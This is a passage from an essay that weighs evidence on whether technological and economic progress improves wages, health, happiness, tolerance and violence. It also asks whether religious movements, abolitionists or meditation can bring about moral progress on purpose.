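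They argue that higher productivity raises wages only if the new tools increase demand for workers and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain.

The first condition depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Imagine a warehouse where 100 people pack 10,000 boxes a day. Robots allow 20 people to pack the same number. Output per worker has risen from 100 boxes to 500, but the firm has no reason to hire a twenty-first packer or pay more to get one, unless cheaper packing brings in many new orders. An employer pays for what one more worker would add, which is marginal productivity, and average output is a poor guide to that. Wages do better when a technology creates new tasks, as Henry Ford's car factories did for engineers, clerks and mechanics.

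The cotton gin shows why they add the second condition. Eli Whitney's machine of 1793 made it cheap to remove the seeds from cotton, so American planters wanted far more slaves to grow and pick it. Planters moved about a million slaves to the cotton states and worked them harder, and the slaves got none of the gain.

The main criticism is that competition between employers can spread the gains even when workers have little bargaining power. A mill owner who pays a worker less than he is worth will lose him to another mill. British real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900, although most working men could not vote until 1867 or 1884 and only about one worker in ten belonged to a union even in the 1890s. Allen's model reproduces the upturn in wages with capital and savings but no unions. Acemoglu and Johnson can reply that workers had some influence before these dates, through strikes,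 mass petitions and the limits Parliament put on factory hours.

Both sides have a point. Above all, the slaves lacked the right to leave, and workers who can leave may not need a union to get a pay rise. But employers and landlords have seldom granted that right voluntarily. In America it took the Civil War, so even the critics' account depends on an effort separate from technical progress.

Acemoglu and Johnson also want governments to steer inventors towards tools that help workers and away from those that merely replace them. Critics object that nobody can tell in advance which tools those are, and the weavers' story supports them. An official in 1780 who wanted to protect weavers should have welcomed the spinning machines, because they brought the weavers twenty-five good years. He could hardly have known that cheap yarn would also make it worth inventing a machine to weave it. Governments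 may do better to help people once they have lost their work, which nobody did adequately for the weavers. (Whether AI will create enough new tasks to keep workers valuable is a separate question.)

### Fewer dead children and fewer poor people

The case for the welfare link is much stronger if we look at the whole world and measure more than wages. Before 1800, nearly half of all children probably died before growing up. The United Nations group that estimates child mortality puts deaths before the age of five at 93 per 1,000 births in 1990 and 37 in 2023. About 4.8 million children under five still died in 2023, down from nearly 13 million in 1990. The World Bank now defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 a day in 2021 prices. More than four people in ten were that poor in 1990, and the Bank's estimate for 2025 is about one in ten, or some 800 million people.

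No amount of goodwill could have achieved this with the tools of 1800. But inventions seldom reached people by themselves. In the 1960s doctors showed that a mixture of water, salt and sugar saves most of those who would otherwise die of diarrhoea. The ingredients cost a few pence, yet in Bangladesh the charity BRAC had to send workers from house to house throughout the 1980s to teach about twelve million mothers to mix it.

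China accounts for nearly three quarters of the fall in extreme poverty over the past four decades. Around 1980 its government let families farm their own plots and sell what they grew above a quota, and by 1984 the grain harvest was a third larger than in 1978. Hybrid rice and extra fertiliser also contributed to the increase. But twenty years earlier, the same government had presided over the worst famine in history when it forced farmers into communes. Officials seized the farmers' grain, which tractors and fertiliser would not have prevented.

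The hardest evidence to interpret comes from American cities, where deaths from infectious disease fell steeply in the early twentieth century. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller compared 13 cities that began to filter and chlorinate their water at different times between 1900 and 1936. In 2005 they reported that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in total deaths and about three quarters of the fall in infant deaths.

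Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees reexamined the question in 2022, using 25 cities and a slightly longer period. They also studied sewage treatment and rules on bacteria in milk. They found that filtration reduced typhoid, but that none of these measures contributed much to the overall decline in deaths, among infants or the whole population. They traced part of the disagreement to mistakes in the infant death figures that Cutler and Miller had used. Because the later study covers more cities and corrects those mistakes, the original estimate now looks much too high.

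A filtration plant is both an invention and something a city council has to vote for and pay for, so a smaller estimate of clean water's effect reduces the credit due to both technology and public action. If clean water did not save most of those children, the obvious candidates are better food and housing, smaller families, and mothers who knew about germs. Some of these come with higher incomes, which would support the optimist's answer, but Anderson, Charles and Rees did not show which of them mattered.

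Michael Kremer and colleagues combined randomised trials from poor countries in which researchers gave treated water to some households and not others. They estimate that water treatment cuts deaths among young children by about a quarter. Chlorine has been cheap for a century, but the families who still drink dirty water need someone to deliver it. Delivery is the least automatic part of the link between technology and welfare.

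### Does any of this make people happier?

Material welfare, as defined here, doesn't include happiness, but few people would care much about progress that left everyone as miserable as before. In *Technological Progress and Human Happiness*, the philosopher Rescher (1979) argued that technology could do little for happiness. He agreed that medicine, sanitation and heating had enormously reduced suffering, but said that removing something bad isn't the same as adding something good, just as joy is more than the absence of sorrow.

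Rescher used an old formula, which he credited to the school of Epicurus, in which satisfaction is what you attain divided by what you expect. A family that has 50 units of comfort and expects 50 has a satisfaction of 1. If a generation later it has 80 but expects 100, its satisfaction has dropped to 0.8, although nobody in the family would want to go back.

This would explain a strange pattern in American opinion polls. In 1939, 61% of respondents said Americans had been happier thirty years earlier, but the same proportion said they would not want to live in those days. In 1949, 73% thought people's health was improving, but only 21% thought their inner happiness was. The proportion calling themselves "very happy" was 39% in 1946 and 30% in 1965, after two decades of rapidly rising prosperity.

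The polls are weaker evidence than they look. Different organisations ran them with different wording, and the figure for 1949 was 43%, so some of the movement is noise. Rescher says that people everywhere think too well of the past, which is enough reason to distrust their opinion of how happy their parents were. His account of expectations also depends on progress slowing down. People who expect the next decade's gains to match the last decade's will be disappointed if the gains shrink, but pleasantly surprised if they grow. To rule out the pleasant surprise, he has to add that expectations rise faster whenever they are met, a much stronger claim that the polls don't test.

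The economist Richard Easterlin found a similar puzzle in 1974, now called the Easterlin paradox. At any one time, richer people in a country say they are happier than poorer people do. Yet when the whole country grows richer over many years, average happiness hardly rises. Easterlin argued that people judge their income by comparing it with other people's. If so, a higher income makes a person happier, but not if everyone else's income rises as much.

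In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied with data from many more countries. People in rich countries are clearly more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones, and each doubling of income goes with a roughly equal rise in satisfaction, at every level of income. They also found that satisfaction tended to rise as countries grew richer, though the United States was an exception. Easterlin answered that they had mistaken the rise in satisfaction during recoveries from recessions for an effect of growth itself. He still thought that growth over decades did not make people more satisfied.

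A related dispute is whether more money stops making people happier above a certain income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day mood stopped improving with income above about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth, who used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, found no such limit in 2021. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers then reanalysed the data together and concluded in 2023 that happiness keeps rising with income for most people. Among roughly the unhappiest fifth, it stopped rising at around $100,000, presumably because money does little to relieve problems such as bereavement or depression.

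These results compare people with different incomes at the same time, so they are weaker evidence about technical progress than the headlines suggested. Easterlin never denied that the rich are happier than the poor. Refuting him requires long records from countries whose economies have grown, and the evidence from those is still mixed. Americans are several times richer than in 1946 but no more likely to call themselves very happy, while life satisfaction has risen in several European countries.

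However, even a flat line would leave out the gain from longer lives. An American born in 1946 could expect to live about 67 years, and one born in 2023 about 78. If they are equally happy in an average year, the second still lives eleven years longer. Surveys also cover only the living, so children who survived but would have died under the conditions of 1946 raise the average only if they grow up to be happier than average.

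## Do richer and better-informed societies behave better?

Rescher suspected that people remember the past too fondly to judge how happy it was. They seem to make the same mistake about morals. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) examines 177 questions that pollsters asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people were becoming more or less honest, kind or moral. On 84% of the questions, most respondents saw a decline. This was as common in the early surveys as in the late ones, and surveys from 59 other countries gave much the same result.

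Pollsters have also asked people about the present, for example whether others treated them with respect the day before, or whether they had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 such questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. The answers hardly changed between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation. If Americans had grown steadily more selfish, later respondents should have reported fewer acts of kindness.

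The two psychologists suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers but forget bad events faster than good ones, so the present always looks worse than the past. If so, the illusion should disappear for periods that participants can't remember, and it did. They thought people had been about equally good in the year they themselves were born and forty years before that, but had become worse since. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* independently repeated this experiment and gave it the highest score for replicability.

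This evidence removes one common argument for pessimism, but it doesn't help optimists much. American output per head more than doubled between 1965 and 2020, and on this evidence people were no kinder at the end. The share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. But in one survey, 59% thought that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and about half said the same of gay people and people with disabilities. If wealth improves morals, it may do so by changing whom people care about, without making them more helpful to those they already cared about.

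### Rising incomes and tolerance

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argues that a country tends to become more tolerant, more generous to the poor and more democratic when most of its people feel they are getting ahead, and tends to go backwards when they feel stuck.

Friedman explained the mechanism in a 2006 lecture, *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*. People judge their living standard against what they and their parents used to have and against what others around them have. Friedman assumes that these two comparisons are substitutes, so someone who is doing well by one worries less about the other. People can't all live better than each other, but they can all live better than their parents did. When that happens, they have less reason to resist immigrants or minorities who are catching up. Friedman cites a large body of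 evidence that people make both comparisons, but he says it is "simply an assumption" that the two are substitutes.

On this account, a high income does little for morals once people are used to it. Morals improve when incomes are growing, and only if the growth reaches the typical family. This is encouraging for poor countries, which need not become rich before they become democratic. South Korea grew very fast from the early 1960s and turned from a military dictatorship into a democracy while it was still much poorer than the United States. But the theory also implies that even a rich society will start to lose its moral gains if it stops growing.

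Much of Friedman's evidence comes from the United States. Agitation against immigrants was ugly in the 1880s and 1890s, when he says most people's incomes were stagnating. It eased after 1900 and returned in the 1920s, when Congress set quotas that favoured people from north-western Europe. Congress scrapped the quotas in the prosperous 1960s. Hostility rose again in the 1980s and early 1990s, then faded in the boom that followed. The main exception is the Depression of the 1930s, when almost everyone was falling behind and Americans became more generous.

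Friedman discusses this exception at length and grants that wars can override the economics. When he presented the book at the Carnegie Council, an audience member mentioned Gujarat, an Indian state where hatred of Muslims grew even as incomes rose fast, and much poorer Bihar, which stayed free of religious intolerance. Friedman answered that nobody would expect economics to be the only factor.

Half a dozen swings in one country can't establish much when so many other factors were involved, particularly since the worst slump doesn't fit the theory. Events since 2006 are a fairer test, because Friedman didn't know about them when he formed the theory. He expected China to become significantly more liberal and democratic "within our lifetimes" if it kept growing. Chinese income per head has more than tripled since then, but in 2018 the government abolished presidential term limits. In the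 United States, median household income after inflation was lower in 2014 than in 1999, yet Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 35% to 55% over the same years.

The theory fits immigration better, since a candidate who promised to restrict it won the presidency in 2016, after that long stagnation. Evidently people can become more tolerant of one group while becoming less tolerant of another, and we can't predict from Friedman's mechanism which group will be which.

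### Security in childhood

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel emphasised security more than growth. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), they argued that people who grow up taking survival for granted care more about choosing how to live for the rest of their lives, and are more willing to let others choose too. People who grow up hungry or afraid prefer order, conformity and their own group. Because values form early, a society changes mainly as secure generations replace insecure ones, which takes decades.

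Their evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has put similar questions to people in dozens of countries since 1981. They arranged the answers along two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and countries tend to move towards the secular end as they industrialise. The other runs from "survival" to "self-expression" values and includes trust in other people, acceptance of homosexuality and willingness to sign a petition. Countries tend to move towards self-expression once most of their people are secure and work in services instead of factories.

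People in rich countries score much higher on self-expression than people in poor ones, and within rich countries the young usually score higher than the old. The theory also seems to hold when living conditions worsen. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian incomes and life expectancy fell sharply, and Russians moved back towards survival values.

Money alone doesn't explain the pattern. Historically Protestant countries score higher than their incomes predict, and formerly communist ones score lower. Oil has made some Gulf states as rich as western Europe without making them as tolerant. Inglehart and Welzel can answer that oil money doesn't change how people work or make them less dependent on their families and rulers. This is reasonable, but it attributes tolerance to education and independent work instead of comfort. Comparisons between countries also can't show whether security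 made people tolerant or tolerant institutions helped make them secure. And someone who tells an interviewer that they would welcome a foreign neighbour may still vote to keep foreigners out.

### Has violence declined?

Death records are better evidence of how people behave than survey answers. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that almost every kind of violence has declined over the centuries. In medieval England, the yearly homicide rate was roughly 20 per 100,000 people, compared with about one today. European governments stopped burning heretics and torturing suspects. Pinker credits trade, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy, better reasoning, and strong states that punish private revenge.

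The homicide figures are good evidence that people behave better than they used to, but they give little support to the idea that wealth is the reason. Most of the decline in England came before 1800, when ordinary people's incomes had grown very slowly. In the United States the murder rate nearly doubled between 1960 and the mid-1970s, although the 1960s were among the most prosperous years in the country's history. The shift from blood feuds to courts explains the timing of the English decline better than wealth does.

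The argument about war is harder to settle, because one huge war can outweigh hundreds of small ones. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, listed 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The death tolls vary so much that the average is unreliable, since one new war can shift it. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that the true average for the larger wars is about double the recorded one, because the record doesn't yet include the worst wars that the pattern allows. Since 1500, when records improve, large wars seemed to break out at random, with no trend up or down.

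The computer scientist Aaron Clauset found a similar result for wars between states in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war causes more than x deaths falls roughly in proportion to x^−0.53, so a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare.

The drop in large wars since 1940 could be due to chance. From 1823 to 1939, a war with more than 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average, compared with every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which nothing had changed, giving each of the 95 actual wars a size drawn at random from the whole list. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet. He calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century before anyone could rule out luck.

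The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also thought the long peace could be luck. He estimated that if humanity keeps fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that one of them in the next hundred years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he believed that enormous wars result from ordinary decisions by leaders who don't want to lose. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found that a conflict is about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, but wars between states can keep escalating.

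Those who argue for the decline reply that failing to detect a change does not show that nothing changed. Clauset admits that having only 95 wars weakens his test, which could miss a real improvement. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) recounts that Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat objected to inferring "no change" without comparing the periods just before and after the Second World War. Spagat and Stijn van Weezel then made such a comparison and found a significant change under some definitions of a large war. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a later estimate that puts the most likely turning point at 1950, although 1939 and 1965 are also plausible.

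The trend also depends on which wars are counted. The Dupuy Institute's *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023) points out that for the nineteenth century, the standard list of wars between states includes only states that Britain or France recognised. It therefore leaves out wars in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and leaving out earlier wars tends to hide a decline.

Researchers also disagree about whether to adjust for population growth. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no decline in raw death tolls since 1816, but a decline in each person's risk of dying in battle. Cirillo and Taleb found no clear trend over the longer period even after scaling for population. They also quote a reviewer of Pinker's book who asked why anyone should be content with a merely relative decrease. The risk per person seems the better measure of how violent people are, because twice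 as many equally violent people would presumably kill twice as many. But governments start wars, and the number of governments doesn't grow with population.

It remains uncertain whether war has declined. If it has, the reason might be fear of nuclear weapons more than greater kindness, as Haldane would have expected. Still, Spagat is right that much of Pinker's book would stand without the claim about war. The statistics are also a problem for some pessimists. Gray called more intense war the most predictable by-product of scientific progress, but Clauset found no clear change in the sizes of wars over two centuries, which he calls a profound mystery, even though weapons advanced from muskets to guided missiles in that time.

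### One technology at a time

Long trends have too many possible causes. Historians and economists can sometimes get closer to an answer by following a single technology.

The American census counted about 698,000 slaves in 1790, three years before Whitney's cotton gin, and 3.95 million in 1860. The gin's effect was smaller than this increase suggests. The free population grew even faster, so the share of Americans who were slaves fell from about 18% to 13%. Most of the increase came from births, since Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808, and nobody can observe an America without the gin. Prices are better evidence, because a young field hand in New Orleans cost roughly three times as much in 1860 as in the early 1800s, and planters probably paid that much because cotton had made slave labour more profitable.

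The gin increased the profit planters would lose by giving up slavery, so it could have this effect without making anyone crueller. The planters' opinions then seem to have followed their interests. Many leading Southerners of the 1780s had called slavery an evil that would eventually die out, but in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called it "a positive good". The Northern states, which could not grow cotton, had all ended slavery or begun to phase it out by 1804, through court rulings, constitutions or legislation. In the South, slavery ended only after a war, which followed decades of campaigning by religious movements and others.

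Radio gives researchers a more rigorous test, because hills block the signal from some places and not others, regardless of their politics. Maja Adena and four co-authors used this in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015). From 1929 the democratic government put its own slant on radio news, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in districts where more people could listen. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the same transmitters. By the March election, five weeks of Nazi broadcasts had reversed the effect of nearly four years of the previous government's news.

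Later broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities in places with a long history of antisemitism, but fewer to do so where antisemitism had been weak. The March result is less certain than the earlier ones, because stormtroopers were beating and arresting the Nazis' opponents during the campaign. District figures also can't show how any particular listener voted.

David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) applied a similar method to the 1994 Rwandan genocide. The radio station RTLM urged Hutu listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours, and he compared villages that could receive it with villages where hills blocked the signal. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. He attributes about 10% of participation, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Many of them were militiamen in villages near those with reception.

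Prosecutions are an imperfect measure, since courts may accuse innocent people or miss guilty ones. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed about two hundred convicted perpetrators and found that most had joined in because other men pressed them to in person, and few because of the radio. The two findings are compatible, since Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate attributes only 10% of participation to the radio.

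Broadcasting seems to have done good in India. *The Power of TV* (2009), by Robert Jensen and Emily Oster, draws on three years of interviews with women in 180 villages, 21 of which got cable television during the study. After cable arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife or to prefer sons to daughters, and they reported more influence over household decisions. Between 45% and 70% of the gap between rural and urban attitudes disappeared within about two years. The villages that got cable had not been changing faster than the others beforehand, which makes it more likely that television was responsible.

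But 21 villages is a small sample, and viewers may have learned which answers educated interviewers like to hear. A wish to please interviewers is unlikely to explain another of Jensen and Oster's findings, that women had fewer children after cable arrived.

The German case shows most clearly why the effects differed. The transmitters and the hills stayed the same, but the effect reversed when the government changed. RTLM belonged to extremists with connections in the Rwandan government. The Indian channels wanted viewers and attracted them with soap operas about city families in which many women had jobs, money and opinions. As far as anyone knows, the producers had no plan to reform village marriages, so this is a case of automatic improvement. But the channels could also have shown the villagers something worse if it had been more popular.

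### What happens when people feel threatened

RTLM told its listeners that the Tutsi were about to kill or enslave them. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think messages like this work because of how human morality evolved. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they oppose writers who argue that evolution made people loyal to their own group and that moral concern for strangers therefore can't spread very far.

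Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution gave people a flexible moral response. They compare it to the water flea, which grows a protective helmet only if it detects predators while it is developing. In their view, people who meet signs of danger from outsiders, such as infection, raids or competition for scarce food, develop a morality that favours their own group. Where such signs are rare, people can develop a more inclusive morality that extends to strangers and even animals. If the danger returns, or if a politician persuades them that it has, their morality becomes less inclusive.

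This helps explain why Russians' values changed after the Soviet collapse, and why a group of broadcasters could do so much damage without making anyone poorer. It also fits Friedman's better cases, if people whose incomes have stalled come to see immigrants as competitors.

Still, the theory is mostly a hypothesis from evolutionary biology, and some cases are hard for it to explain. The British campaign against the slave trade began in the 1780s, when infectious disease was widespread and most Britons were poor by modern standards. War is the clearest threat from outsiders, yet British women over thirty got the vote in 1918, in the last year of the First World War. Buchanan and Powell could say that an external enemy sometimes makes people more inclusive towards their fellow citizens. But unless they specify in advance who will count as a fellow citizen, the theory will fit any outcome.

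They do not claim that safety is enough. Safe and prosperous people are able to care about strangers, but somebody still has to make the case for doing so and build institutions that protect the result. On this view, higher welfare makes moral progress possible but does not produce it, and optimists need a much stronger link. Technology can increase the danger through weapons and propaganda, as well as reduce it through vaccines and good harvests.

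### Are people becoming better thinkers?

For most of the twentieth century, each generation did better on IQ tests than the one before. In the 1980s, the political scientist James Flynn showed that scores had risen in many countries by about three points a decade. At that rate, a person with an average score would have scored about 118 by the standards of sixty years earlier. The rise had been hard to see because testing companies regularly adjusted the scale to keep the average at 100.

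Flynn thought that schools and modern jobs had taught people to think in abstract categories, not that our great-grandparents were stupid. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns points on the test is that both are mammals. Flynn also thought that this habit had made people better at moral argument. He and his brother asked their father, born in 1885, how he would feel if he woke up black, and he replied that nobody had ever woken up black. People who won't consider an imaginary case like this can't easily test whether a rule is fair.

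The most direct route anyone has suggested from modern life to better moral judgement is through rising IQ scores, and Pinker adopted this idea as one explanation for the decline of violence. However, the psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues have found that people who do well on intelligence tests are about as likely as others to favour evidence for their own side. IQ scores can therefore rise without people becoming more intellectually mature.

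The rise in test scores has also stopped in some countries. In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that scores among Norwegian conscripts rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and fell for those born later. The same fall appears between older and younger brothers, so neither immigration nor larger families among the less educated can explain it. They concluded that something in people's surroundings had changed, but could not say what. It might be changes in schooling, less reading or less practice at this kind of puzzle. Scores have also fallen in Denmark and Finland.

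Literacy is closer to what people need in daily life. In December 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the latest results of its adult skills survey, which tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Average literacy had risen significantly over the previous decade only in Finland and Denmark. It had stayed level or fallen everywhere else with comparable figures. About a quarter of adults scored at or below the lowest of the survey's five levels, meaning they could manage short, simple texts at best.

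Ageing populations, and immigrants who took the test in a second language, probably account for part of the decline. But over the same decade, most adults in these countries acquired a smartphone, which gave them access to more text than any library in Condorcet's France could hold. Nearly unlimited information did not, by itself, make most of these populations better readers. The tests took place in 2022 and 2023, too early to show how AI systems affect their users' judgement.

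## Can moral growth be brought about on purpose?

Wealth and information do not reliably make people behave better, so moral progress may need people who set out to bring it about. Bergson's call for a larger soul shows at most that mankind needs spiritual growth. The providentialist answer works only if three further claims are true:

1. Possibility: people who try to become better, through prayer, meditation or teaching, end up treating others better.
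2. Spread: the change passes from a few people to a whole society.
3. Timing: it arrives before new powers have done harm that nobody can repair.

Historians and psychologists can test these claims without settling whether God exists, because a change in how people treat each other looks the same whether grace or a good teacher produced it.

### Fogel's awakenings

The economic historian Robert Fogel, a self-described secular Jew, believed that religious revivals had repeatedly reformed the United States. His work on American slavery, which helped win him a Nobel prize, found that slavery was efficient and profitable, so economic failure could not explain its end. According to Hull's *Great awakenings*, Fogel concluded that a religious vision had made slavery morally intolerable.

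Fogel, in *The Phases of the Four Great Awakenings*, a summary of his book of 2000, describes cycles of about a hundred years. New technologies outpace people's capacity to cope with the ethical and practical problems they raise. A religious revival follows and lasts about a generation. The converts then take their new ethics into politics and win reforms. Finally, opponents challenge the programme and the coalition behind it breaks up, often after the next revival has begun. Carpenter (2001), in *The Fourth Great Awakening or Apostasy*, reprints the dates from the book:

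| Awakening | Religious revival | Political reform | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1730–60 | 1760–90: American Revolution | 1790–1820 |
| Second | 1800–40 | 1840–70: temperance, abolition of slavery | 1870–1920 |
| Third | 1890–1930 | 1930–70: labour reforms, civil rights | from 1970 |
| Fourth | from 1960 | from 1990: campaigns against abortion and for family values | still to come |

The second cycle fits the theory best. In the early nineteenth century, American preachers taught that anyone could win salvation by struggling against sin, whereas many of their predecessors had held that God chose the saved in advance. Their converts then campaigned against the nation's sins, including drink and slavery, to make America fit for Christ's return.

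The historian Bratt objects in *God & Mammon, Inc* that even here the path from revival to reform was far from straight. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison renounced all coercion, yet slavery ended in an enormous war, with many evangelicals on both sides. Bratt also points out that the liberal ministers of Fogel's third awakening opposed revivalism. The Pentecostals and others who were holding revivals at the time showed little enthusiasm for the ministers' social programme.

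The first awakening may not have been a single event. *A “Great Awakening”?* recounts the historian Jon Butler's 1982 argument that the label distorts the extent and unity of the colonial revivals. It is also hard to identify a new technology that had overwhelmed Nathan Cole, a Connecticut farmer who rushed from his fields to hear the preacher George Whitefield.

Fogel took his framework from the historian William McLoughlin, who in 1978 also thought that a fourth awakening had begun around 1960. But according to First Things' *The Fourth Great Awakening and the Future of Egalitarianism*, McLoughlin meant hippies, Zen and the Woodstock festival, while Fogel meant conservative Protestants. Robert Sugden, reviewing Fogel's book in *Let me dream a little dream for you* (Times Higher Education, 2000), was surprised that a pioneer of statistical history gave so few statistics on religious enthusiasm.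 Without such statistics, anyone can pick the revival that suits the reform they want to explain. Carpenter, an evangelical himself, reads the same three centuries as a series of apostasies that each weakened his movement.

Events since 2000 support Fogel only in part. In 2022 the Supreme Court let states ban abortion, as the religious right had wanted for decades, but in 2015 it had required every state to allow same-sex marriage. Gallup found that the share of Americans who belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque fell from 70% in 1999 to 47% in 2020, a decline that doesn't fit a religious awakening. Fogel's cycles are too loose to count as a law of history, but a more modest version of his thesis is still plausible: religious movements sometimes supply the people and the conviction for reforms that economic forces would not have produced.

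### Quakers, evangelicals and the slave trade

British abolition is the best case for checking whether moral growth can be brought about on purpose. Quakers owned and traded slaves, but in the 1680s a few began to object that slavery required violence and encouraged pride and luxury, all of which their faith condemned. The historian Christopher Brown explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Quakers had no priesthood that could silence the objectors by calling them unorthodox. Even so, Quakers took until the 1760s and 1770s to agree that a slaveholder could not remain a member. By then many feared that they had become less devout than their grandparents, and giving up slaves was a way to recover their identity.

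So a religious community did change its own conduct, though this required a sacrifice. But conviction seems to have succeeded where people could do without slaves. In places like Pennsylvania, slaves were usually 5% or 10% of the population and did much the same work as poor whites. Barbados, a sugar colony that depended on slavery, also had many Quakers, but the objectors there failed.

Spreading the conviction was a different problem, because most Britons already thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, compares them to people today who know that meat production is cruel and eat meat anyway. He thinks the American Revolution got people talking about slavery because American patriots blamed British merchants for it and the British blamed American planters. Both sides then had a reason to raise a subject that almost everyone had found convenient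 to ignore.

The campaigners who organised in London in 1787 used this opening well. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, report that Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade in 1791–92, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of all adult men. Support had spread well beyond the three largest Protestant churches outside the Church of England, since only about 3.5% of adults were members of those churches in 1807.

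The best-known economic explanation of abolition is the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that the sugar colonies were already declining and that abolition served British capitalism. Most specialists now reject the claim about decline. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52% of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and the share was rising. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years, and that some 5,000 Britons died. Ships, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05% of national income a year. Most of the rest is lost trade, and its estimated size depends on guesses about how trade would otherwise have grown, but even a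 much smaller loss would be hard to explain by economic self-interest.

Political explanations account for abolition better. Before 1807 the abolitionists had only about thirty committed supporters in the House of Commons. They won because the aristocrats who dominated Parliament needed to look responsive to the public, and ending the slave trade was less dangerous to them than giving more people the vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Protestants outside the established Church made up about 21% of voters and often held the balance between the parties. Parliament passed its law to free the colonial slaves in 1833. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the domestic balance of power mattered most, though religious campaigners were also needed to exploit it.

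The campaigners were also not much like Bergson's mystics, who love all mankind equally. Many of them feared that God would punish England. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen asked why the country was suffering war and told his readers to look for the source of God's wrath in Africa and the West Indies. Most abolitionists knew little about African cultures and had even less respect for them. Brown suspects that all of them, except perhaps the Quaker teacher Anthony Benezet, had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as abolition. This should encourage anyone who wants moral progress, since it means that a movement can free strangers even when its members have mixed motives.

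Outside Britain, abolition often depended on force. At the peak of the naval campaign, around 1850, over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was hunting slave ships, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols freed about 150,000 people in all, while slavers shipped about 525,000 across the Atlantic in an average decade between 1811 and 1850. Planters in Brazil and Cuba had not changed their minds about slavery, and the trade collapsed only after Brazil, under British pressure, began to enforce a ban in 1850 and Cuba did the same in 1867.

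Brown argues that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. This overlooks Haiti, where the slaves rose in 1791 and freed themselves. He is surely right that abolition was not inevitable, but a single case can't show how likely it was. Brown himself called it "very unlikely" in one interview and declined to call it unlikely in another.

### Meditation and conduct

Experiments can test the possibility claim more directly. In 2018 the psychologists Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil combined randomised trials of meditation in healthy adults. On average, meditators became more compassionate and empathetic, but not less aggressive or prejudiced, and they felt no more connected to others. Compassion rose only when the meditation teacher was an author of the study, and when the comparison group was on a waiting list rather than doing another activity. The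 teachers' enthusiasm and the participants' wish to please them may therefore explain much of the result.

Feeling compassionate is also different from helping. In a small experiment from 2013, Paul Condon and colleagues gave each participant the last free chair in a waiting room, and then an actor came in on crutches, wincing. Half of those who had taken an eight-week meditation course gave up their seat, compared with 16% of those on the waiting list for the course. In 2020, Daniel Berry and colleagues reviewed trials that measured how people behaved after mindfulness training, in which they practise paying attention to the present moment. The review left out courses that also taught ethics, and found that mindfulness training made people somewhat more likely to help someone in distress.

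But mindfulness can also make people behave worse. Michael Poulin and colleagues reported in 2021 that a short session made people more willing to volunteer for a charity if they thought of themselves mainly as part of a group, but less willing if they thought of themselves as independent. Andrew Hafenbrack and colleagues found in experiments published in 2022 that focusing on the breath reduced people's guilt about wrongs they had done, and with it their willingness to make amends. Meditation in which people directed kind wishes towards others did not have this drawback.

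A nine-month German project with about 300 participants supports the same conclusion. Anne Böckler, Tania Singer and colleagues found that compassion exercises made people more generous, but attention exercises did not. This fits one providentialist claim, that a technique for calming the mind is no substitute for caring about the right things. However, the gains are modest, and the people whose conduct worries others probably don't sign up for months of compassion training.

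### Religion and generosity

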